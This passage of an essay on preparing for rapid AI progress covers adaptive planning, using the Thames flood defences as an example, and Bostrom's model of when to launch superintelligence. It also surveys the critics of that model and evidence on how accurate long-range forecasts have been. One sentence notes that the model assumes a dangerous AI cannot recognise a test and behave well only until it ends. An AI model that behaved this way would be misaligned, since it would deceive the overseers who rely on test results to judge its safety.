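MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the major challenges of the past century were "not even close to foreseeable" in 1925, even for someone trying hard to predict them. They therefore recommend measures that would improve decisions about almost any problem. Governments could give officials who handle sensitive information access to the best AI models, which those officials often lacked in 2025. Developers could build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and governments could start using them early enough to learn when to trust them.

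But it is hard to tell in advance whether a general measure will work. In 1925 governments had a general institution for settling disputes, the League of Nations, but it did not prevent the Second World War. An institution with a broad purpose is of little use if it lacks the power or support to act in a crisis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose agreeing in advance on a trigger, an observable event that sets off a prepared response. Their example is the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Each advance in AI may look modest compared with the one before, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening unless a trigger provides one.

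### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

People can also prepare by developing protective technologies sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002) and called it differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because so many countries could develop it. For the most destructive technologies, a single breach of a ban might be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies developed, and so the order in which they arrived. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

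*Differential Technology Development* describes several ways for one technology to make another less dangerous. One is to modify the dangerous technology, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons. Others are to reduce the harm it causes, as a vaccine would for an engineered virus, or to replace it, as solar power can replace coal. Governments can often speed up such protective technologies by paying for them. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so a government that buys panels early helps them become cheaper than coal sooner.

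Protection also needs less agreement than restraint. Suppose five laboratories could each develop a dangerous technology, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. If five foundations could each fund a protective technology, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one funds it is also about 83 per cent. Sandberg sees this as an important advantage of speeding up protective technologies over banning dangerous ones.

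Slowing the dangerous technology can still help by giving people time to protect themselves as well as time to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain how to extend their model of speed limits to cover a harmful technology that may become safe as people develop protections, though perhaps less readily once it has spread widely. If engineers have a 20 per cent chance of completing a protection in any given year, a three-year delay gives them a 49 per cent chance of completing it before the delay ends.

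The approach works only if people can tell which technologies are protective. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it in developing a stealth bomber. Sandberg warns that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to classify, and AI is an example. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could help defend against nanotechnology's dangers, but people who think superintelligence is more dangerous would want the opposite order.

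Narrower protections are easier to agree on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers have not thoroughly tested many of the safeguards against biological misuse of AI, and users can remove some of them from open-weight models. It concludes that better pathogen detection and faster development of vaccines and drugs are likely to be important. These would also help against a natural epidemic, so governments have reason to pay for them whatever they believe about AI.

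### Planning without a forecast

Planners usually predict the future and then look for the plan that suits it best. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, starts with the plans and looks for the futures in which they would fail. It has four steps:

1. List several possible plans.
2. Work out how each would perform in many plausible futures, often thousands, without first deciding how likely each future is.
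3. Identify the conditions in which each plan does badly.
4. Improve the plans to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

A simplified choice about London's flood defences shows how this works. The invented figures are total costs in billions of pounds, including flood damage.

| | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the existing barrier | 1 | 6 | 30 |
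| Build the largest barrier now | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Prepare now and decide later | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Repairing London's existing flood barrier is cheapest if the sea rises slowly, but costs £21 billion more than the best plan if it rises fast. Building the largest barrier now could waste £7 billion. Preparing and deciding later is never more than £2 billion worse than the best plan, so it is the most robust of the three. It would do badly if the sea rose so fast that the city flooded before builders could finish a new barrier. Planners could reduce that danger by reserving the land and completing the designs beforehand.

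Planners using this method don't assign probabilities to futures, but they still have to choose which ones to include. If they left out the fast rise, repairing the existing barrier would look as robust as preparing, because neither plan would be more than £1 billion worse than the best plan in any remaining future.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND study, which researchers directed, checked and revised. The study recommends preparing for a range of futures rather than trying to settle when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Expert staff and the ability to test AI systems would be useful whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. Other policies depend on how fast AI progresses. Strict near-term safety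 requirements make most sense if progress will be fast, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it will be slow.

### How London plans for the sea

Adaptive pathways add a timetable to this kind of planning. People choose a first step, keep several later steps available, and decide in advance what evidence would make them switch from one sequence to another. England's Environment Agency used this approach in its plan for tidal flooding in London, as its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains. The plan, first published in 2012, benefits about 1.4 million people.

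The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, opened in 1984, and its engineers designed it to last until 2030. *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* gives the reasons for using pathways to plan what comes next: great uncertainty about extreme water levels, decisions with effects lasting many decades, and high costs that nobody could recover. The planners proceeded roughly as follows:

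1. They worked out how high the water could rise before the existing defences became inadequate.
2. They listed ways to cope with higher water. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) describes four: improving the barrier, adding places to store floodwater, building a new barrier, or building one with locks so that boats could pass while it closed more often.
3. They chose what to monitor. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) mentions ten indicators, ranging from sea level to the number of people living on the floodplain.
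4. They worked backwards from the date when they would need new defences, allowing for the time needed to plan and build them.
5. They arranged to check the indicators every five years and revise the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The fourth step uses a measurement to trigger a decision. A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* dates the decision by subtracting this lead time from the date when an indicator will reach its threshold. Suppose the existing defences can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, so the threshold is 60 years away. If a new barrier takes 25 years to plan and build, the government has to decide within 35 years. But if the sea might soon rise by 1.5 centimetres a year, the threshold could be only 40 years away, and a careful government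 would decide within 15.

Waiting has already proved useful in planning London's flood defences. PreventionWeb reports that research lowered the worst-case estimate for sea levels this century, which made it unlikely that the city would need a barrage to shut out the tide completely. Planners might have built one if they had committed to the earlier estimate.

The first full review then changed several dates. Sea level had risen about as fast as the plan anticipated, according to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), so the barrier's replacement date remained 2070. But the barrier was closing more often, so the deadline for raising the defences upstream moved from 2065 to 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* adds that the agency brought forward the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval.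 The agency also increased the planning time for defences downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Much of the correction therefore allowed more time for planning.

The review is encouraging, but the test was easy because the sea behaved much as expected and the agency still had decades left when it found that its timetable was too short.

### When the transition lasts only a few years

Major changes to the Thames defences take an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024). London has time to make them because the sea rises slowly. With a lead time of 25 years and a rise of 1 centimetre a year, the government has to act when the water is 25 centimetres below the threshold.

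Exponential growth allows much less warning. A technology that doubles every six months grows 64-fold during a three-year response, so people have to start responding by the time it reaches one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. The technology may look harmless then, and few people will support expensive measures against it. If the response takes only three months, people can wait until the technology reaches about 71 per cent of that level, when the evidence should be much stronger.

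Adaptive pathways can therefore suit a rapid transition if people complete the slow parts of the response beforehand. A parliament can give a regulator emergency powers years before she needs them, and she can hire staff, agree on definitions and rehearse what to do. None of this requires predicting when the emergency will come. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about unemployment. A government can wait for evidence of job losses before it pays larger benefits, but it may need years to set up the system for paying them.

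The measurements would also have to be faster and harder to manipulate. A technology that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold between reviews held five years apart. Developers can train an AI model to do well on a particular test, whereas nobody can change the tide to get a lower reading. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

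Even a good indicator may not lead to a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that governments should commit to automatic responses, since thresholds are hard to define and the right response depends on circumstances. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, prefers "if-then" rules that automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension.

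MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger shows why definitions matter. If AI writes most of a laboratory's code but people still choose and direct nearly all the experiments, its managers could reasonably disagree about whether AI has automated half the labour. A fully automatic rule might impose a long suspension by mistake, while a purely advisory one would be easy to ignore. As a compromise, the trigger could impose a short, mild restriction that lapses unless the regulator renews it. The regulator would then have to examine the evidence, and a false alarm would do limited damage.

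Another option is to start the intelligence explosion earlier, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest could stretch it out and make the transition less abrupt. If people find more of the possible software improvements now, AI will have fewer left to find in a rush later, so the fastest period may be slower. But starting earlier also leaves less time to prepare, which makes it a poor choice for a government that has barely begun to prepare.

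### Would the preparation be wasted?

Preparation could be wasted if the intelligence explosion never happens or brings problems that nobody prepared for. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation costs little, and that waiting for clear signs of danger would be like trying to buy home insurance after a fire has started. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning, if taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones, and a badly designed rule may protect large companies from smaller competitors.

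Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on its cost, the chance of a crisis, and how likely it is to help in the crisis that comes. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis. A plan for one specific danger would prevent 50 units of harm, but has only a 10 per cent chance of fitting the crisis. Its average benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.5, which is less than it costs. Expert staff and good monitoring might prevent only 15 units of harm, but would help in 80 per cent of crises. Their average benefit is 0.1 × 0.8 × 15 = 1.2, which is more than they cost. The objection that we might prepare for the wrong problem is therefore much stronger against detailed plans for speculative dangers than against general measures. A detailed plan is easier to justify when people already understand the danger well.

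Even sensible preparation may be useless if people leave too little time for it. Sarma and colleagues expect many of the measures they discuss to come too late under the shortest credible forecasts. They recommend starting immediately and giving priority to whatever people can finish quickly. A government that takes those forecasts seriously would do better to train existing inspectors this year than to design a new international agency that might open in ten years.

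Starting early is easiest when people can see a specific danger coming. Sandberg gives the example of quantum-resistant encryption. Quantum computers could one day break nearly all the encryption systems now in use, and cryptographers began developing replacements long before anyone had built a powerful enough machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for such encryption in August 2024. These protect only the organisations that adopt them, so the work has to start early enough to give everyone time to switch.

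## The case that delay costs more than it saves

While a society prepares for a new technology, people go without its benefits. If a new vaccine would save 1,000 lives a day, a regulator who spends an extra month on it lets about 30,000 people die. Nobody can say which people the vaccine would have saved, so these victims get less attention than the victims of a dangerous drug. This, together with the loss aversion Sunstein described, probably leads governments to underestimate the harm of waiting.

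A pause can also create dangers. If it leaves a less careful country in the lead, a cautious government may lose the technology's benefits without becoming any safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, partly in reply to calls for a halt. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack accumulates. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use, because a person who refuses to play roulette stays safe.

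### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It then raises life expectancy if

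(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 per cent.

This figure has no bearing on whether to launch now or later. Someone who could have a much safer system in five years would be foolish to accept a 97 per cent risk today. Bostrom also denies that the figure makes such a risk acceptable, because it leaves out much that matters besides average lifespan.

The threshold depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. Bostrom's formulas give these results:

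| Life after a successful launch | Risk below which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all valued equally | 97 per cent |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3 per cent annually | 44 per cent |
| The same, but with life twice as good as now | 72 per cent |
| 60 years, all valued equally | 33 per cent |

Even the lowest of these risks is far above what most people would accept from a new technology. But someone who cares more about the next few decades than about the year 3000 has much less reason to take such a risk than the headline figure suggests.

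### How long to wait

If safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, people have to decide how long to wait before launching. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let *p* be the risk that a launch now would kill everyone, and *s* the rate at which research reduces that risk. For example, *s* = 0.2 means the risk falls by about 18 per cent a year.

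Waiting a little longer has a cost and two benefits, here in years of life per year of delay:

- A person may die before the launch and lose the chance of a much longer life. This costs *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.
- The launch becomes safer, which is worth *sp*/*m*<sub>1</sub>.
- The person lives through the year of waiting, which is worth 1.

The cost equals the benefits when the risk has fallen to

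*p*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*)

and that is the time to launch. If the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub>, the wait is (1/*s*) ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>/*p*\*), or zero if the starting risk is already below *p*\*. This agrees with the formula in Bostrom's first appendix, which uses *r* for the same rate. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, it gives:

| Rate of safety progress, *s* | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
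|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 per cent | 54 per cent | None |
| 0.08 | 8 per cent | 23 per cent | 9.6 years |
| 0.2 | 18 per cent | 11 per cent | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 63 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 3.0 years |

The wait is longest when progress is neither slow nor fast. When progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. At *s* = 0.02, a year's delay lowers the launch risk by about 1 percentage point, but each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, which lowers their chance of reaching the longer life by about 1.25 points. When progress is fast, most of the danger is gone within a few years, so waiting longer adds little safety.

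At *s* = 0.2, about 17 per cent of people alive today would die during the wait. The wait would still be worthwhile for the average person, whose chance of reaching the longer life would rise from 50 to 74 per cent.

Very long waits require both a high starting risk and slow progress. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3, which a reader who reran the model identified as a misprint.)

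The best launch date also differs from person to person. At *s* = 0.2, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch after about 2 years, when the risk is 33 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 10 years, until the risk has fallen to 7 per cent. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch, so a government that gives extra weight to the sick and the poor should launch sooner.

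### Moving quickly, then pausing

Safety research is unlikely to progress steadily. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system and use its abilities in their work. In one of his scenarios, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. For this scenario, he assumes that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, expect life after a launch to be twice as good, and are somewhat averse to risk.

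| Launch risk when the system first exists | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None |
| 5 per cent | 3.6 months |
| 20 per cent | 1.3 years |
| 50 per cent | 1.3 years |
| 80 per cent | 6.3 years |

Bostrom therefore advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one scenario, where the capability would normally take ten years to arrive and the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best plan is to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

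A brief pause can leave much of the danger in place. A 50 per cent risk would still be about 26 per cent after 1.3 years, and the launch would go ahead because another year of research would lower it by little more than one percentage point. The advice to hurry also assumes that the early months of study will be productive however fast developers reach them. If researchers arrive without the tools or staff to study the system, much of that benefit could disappear.

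Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing a date in advance. Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at the time. A test at the very start would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent if the system passed and raise it to about 80 per cent if it failed.

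Developers who can test a system should launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. As Bostrom points out, tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The model also assumes that a dangerous system cannot recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

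### How pauses go wrong

Bostrom stresses that nobody can simply choose a launch date, and that trying to delay a launch may have side effects. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

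Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance abruptly when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* similarly argues that a laboratory that waits has more computing power when it resumes, so a pause changes how fast it moves afterwards as well as when it starts. A pause also does nothing about the danger from existing AI systems, and it prolongs people's exposure to them without whatever protection a better system might provide.

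How likely these problems are depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might encourage military development or continue after it was no longer needed. An international ban could prevent work from moving abroad, but it would need strict enforcement, which might become oppressive. Bostrom is more favourable to limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

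The kind of pause he prefers may not last as long as he advises. When he wrote the paper, it was unclear which developer was ahead, and any lead was a few months at most. A developer with a three-month lead cannot pause alone for 1.3 years and stay ahead. Following the "slow to berth" part of his advice would therefore often require the kind of agreement he warns could go wrong.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower. In its main case, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if they race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone at the best time, and 6.7 per cent if both keep to a two-year pause. But computing power grows during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to less than 6. The probabilities follow from the model's assumed hazards and are not forecasts, but the model illustrates how a pause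 can be very valuable while it lasts and still become harder to maintain.

### Who the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, so his calculation treats extinction as the loss of their remaining years and leaves out later generations. A planner who instead wants to minimise the chance of extinction can use the same formula with *m*<sub>1</sub> set to zero and *m*<sub>0</sub> replaced by the yearly risk that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, the best wait at *s* = 0.2 rises from about 8 years to 23. The average life expectancy of people alive today would fall from about 1,040 years to 800, but humanity's chance of survival would rise from about 89 to 97 per cent.

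Even a modest concern for future people can lengthen the wait before launching superintelligence. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considered a case where the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The best wait for people alive today is 8 months, which gives them an average of 1,120 years of life. If they gave up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the launch risk would be about 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

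Bostrom replied that he sees the interests of existing people as only one component of a more plausible moral view, and thinks it useful to work out what each component implies. His earlier work found that very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

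Some people also reject the opposite extreme, in which every possible future person counts as much as a living one, so their enormous number can outweigh any benefit to people alive today. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to judging AI by such a special standard when people judge medicine and even war by ordinary ones. A person could accept this objection and still give something up to prevent extinction, as the commenter's calculation allows.

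Another critic noticed that the model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. In a world of 8 billion, both mean 7.76 billion deaths on average. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the survivors of that killing could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the 97 per cent gamble is even worse.

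Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to advance, even if the results are the same, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the mass killing, but they don't explain why a calculation should ignore the difference between a disaster with survivors and one without. Adding risk aversion about one's own lifespan doesn't explain it either, because each person faces the same odds in both cases.

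The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. It doesn't include the chance that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence either, although Bostrom agrees that this chance would justify a longer wait. If ordinary medicine raised life expectancy to 200 years, the wait at *s* = 0.2 would double to about 16 years. Bostrom thinks longevity research is a good way to reduce the harm from delay, but notes that it has progressed slowly so far.

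### Would the wait ever end?

A critic also worried that a planner who reran the model every year might get the same answer each time. If the best wait today is three years, and people next year also have 40 years left to live on average, the best wait next year might again be three years.

The launch would keep being postponed only if it were not becoming safer. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and *s* = 0.2, the first calculation gives a wait of 7.7 years. Three years later, the risk has fallen to 27 per cent and the remaining wait is 4.7 years, as planned. The date keeps moving if safety research achieves less than expected and planners keep assuming that it is about to improve.

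Bostrom warns that decision-makers could put off a launch each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but stands at the edge thinking "not yet". They will also tend to be neither very old nor very ill, so they may always prefer to wait. He expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad powers over timing.

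### The question of consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, one of the paper's harshest critics, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts people's well-being but ignores most of their other preferences. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others may act on, and he dreads policymakers taking Bostrom's paper literally.

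Häggström's most important criticism is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, whereas a launch would endanger everyone, including people who would have refused. Häggström would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom replied to a similar complaint online that a patient needs to know the odds whoever makes the final decision, and that his analysis can inform the choice without settling who should make it. He also states in the paper that it does not by itself support any particular policy. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent. That demand has its own problem, since a majority that voted to wait would also be deciding for the people who die in the meantime.

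### Faster science and dangerous science

The same problem arises for science as a whole. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science could also bring forward the date when terrorists can engineer deadly viruses. If AI or other research would have produced defences by the original date, people would face the viruses before the defences were ready.

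Clancy weighs these dangers against the historical benefits of science to health and income. If there is no risk that civilisation will collapse, the benefits are larger as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to the annual death rate, or about 12 million extra deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The forecasts that Clancy considers most reliable are well below this level, so even very large disasters do not overturn the case for faster science unless they threaten civilisation itself.

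The risk of extinction could overturn the case against delay. Clancy used forecasts from a tournament that included specialists and superforecasters (people whose short-range predictions have been among the most accurate in such contests). The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures make it better not to speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's current welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures.

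The value of the future matters so much because the expected loss from even a tiny risk grows in proportion to it. An extra 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 0.01 years of current welfare if the future is worth 100 such years, but 100 years if it is worth a million. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and so towards faster science, but someone who trusts the specialists could use the same model to reach the opposite conclusion.

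### Can faster growth shorten a dangerous period?

Concern for future generations does not always favour delay. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping development leaves people exposed to them year after year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that earlier work often assumed instead that a society that stopped developing would be perfectly safe.

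Suppose a society faces a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until it is four times richer, when it can afford to make itself safe. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, this takes about 69 years and the total risk is 29 per cent. If it grows by 4 per cent, it takes about 35 years and the total risk is 16 per cent. Faster growth would lose this advantage only if it at least doubled the yearly risk.

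Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue that richer people will sacrifice more for safety because they gain less from an extra dollar of consumption and have more to lose if they die. Risk may rise at first as technology becomes more powerful, then fall as wealthier people spend more on protection, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the original 2020 version of the paper, Aschenbrenner used the term "time of perils" for the years when a society is powerful enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend much on preventing it.

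The argument is weaker for risks that come from making new discoveries. If each of ten dangerous experiments has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, doing them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while never doing them removes it. Hurrying may also make each experiment more dangerous, because researchers have less time to learn from the last one. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that, if so, faster growth increases this risk, and there can be a limit to how fast a society should grow. They still conclude that the safest growth rate is above zero whenever existing technologies pose any risk.

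Launching superintelligence would be a new and dangerous step of this kind, but it might also end other dangers. The case for hurrying depends on how large those dangers are. In the earlier example, a planner who wanted only to prevent extinction would wait 23 years if other threats posed a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and about 12 years if they posed a risk of 1 per cent a year.

Wealth doesn't guarantee that people will buy safety, either. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 version, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. In reality, a country that makes its laboratories safer pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so it may spend too little however rich it becomes. Aschenbrenner also accepted that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with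 the size of the economy and research becomes much less productive.

The growth argument is about technology advancing in all fields together, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner specify in another version of the 2024 paper, so it is an argument against slowing technology in general. A government could accept it and still slow the most dangerous AI research while speeding up vaccines, since the dangerous period would then start later and end sooner.

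## How far ahead has technological change been foreseen?

To slow the most dangerous research while speeding up vaccines, a government has to judge which research will be dangerous and roughly how soon. Popper argued that nobody can predict their own future discoveries by scientific methods. Still, people often guess at future technology, and researchers have later checked some of those guesses.

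### Scoring old predictions

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. Eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still happen, 4 a mistake, and 5 a forecast the judge found baffling. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent passed.

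The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. They gave their worst to two forecasts of human hibernation, and to those of nuclear explosives for mining and power generation and of cheap ground-based missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. They gave odds as high as five to one, or about 83 per cent, for innovations on a shorter "less likely" list. Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a higher chance than that, and so were hugely overconfident.

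Albright's test was stricter than a cautious government would need, because it counted a forecast as wrong if the innovation came late, just as if it would never come. A government preparing for a new danger would much rather have a warning ten years too early than no warning.

Other researchers have reported very different success rates. Fye and colleagues (2013) scored more than 300 technology forecasts and found that 38 per cent of short-range forecasts succeeded, 39 per cent of medium-range ones, and 14 per cent of those that looked 11 to 30 years ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018) studied forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead and found an average accuracy of 0.76.

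The figures for military technology decades ahead and for technology in general over the next few years are not directly comparable, because one is an average accuracy and the other is a share of successes. The military figure is twice as high, but it is hard to believe that people foresee military technology twice as well over a much longer period. If half of a set of forecasts were fully right and the rest were half right, their average accuracy would be 0.75, although only half had fully succeeded. The treatment of partial successes also affects the score of the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Its success rate is 48 per cent if only full successes count, and 57 per cent if partial ones earn half a mark.

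The forecasts also differed in difficulty. Anyone can score well by predicting that computers will get faster, but forecasters who try to name surprising inventions will often fail. Even the fall from 39 to 14 per cent in Fye and colleagues' results could be partly because people make bolder predictions about the distant future.

Muehlhauser went looking for better evidence and found little. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives seven reasons:

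- Many old forecasts are too vague to score.
- The facts needed to check a precise forecast may be missing.
- Forecasters rarely said how confident they were.
- Researchers usually have no simple method, such as extending a trend, with which to compare the results.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because often nobody planned to check.
- Few studies can show which methods made some forecasts better than others.
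- Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need today.

Someone predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. A forecaster in 1972 made a much clearer prediction, that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The true figure was about 370, up from about 327 in 1972. The forecaster was right that the level would rise and nearly right about how much, which would have been good enough for most decisions about climate policy.

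### Where specialists did better

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who studies expert prediction, avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and waiting. In 1988 and 1997 he asked forecasters how likely various events were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reported the results.

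The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. Tetlock and colleagues scored each estimate with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

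The table combines all three time ranges. The last two columns come from the study's counts of correct and incorrect forecasts, leaving out estimates of exactly 50 per cent.

| | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, others | Actual changes that specialists thought likely | Actual changes that others thought likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 74 per cent | 41 per cent |
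| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 37 per cent | 34 per cent |

Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than other forecasters at foreseeing the weapons' spread, and they did not do this by constantly predicting it. When they thought a country would probably declare itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage on border questions. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times faster on the border questions than on the nuclear ones.

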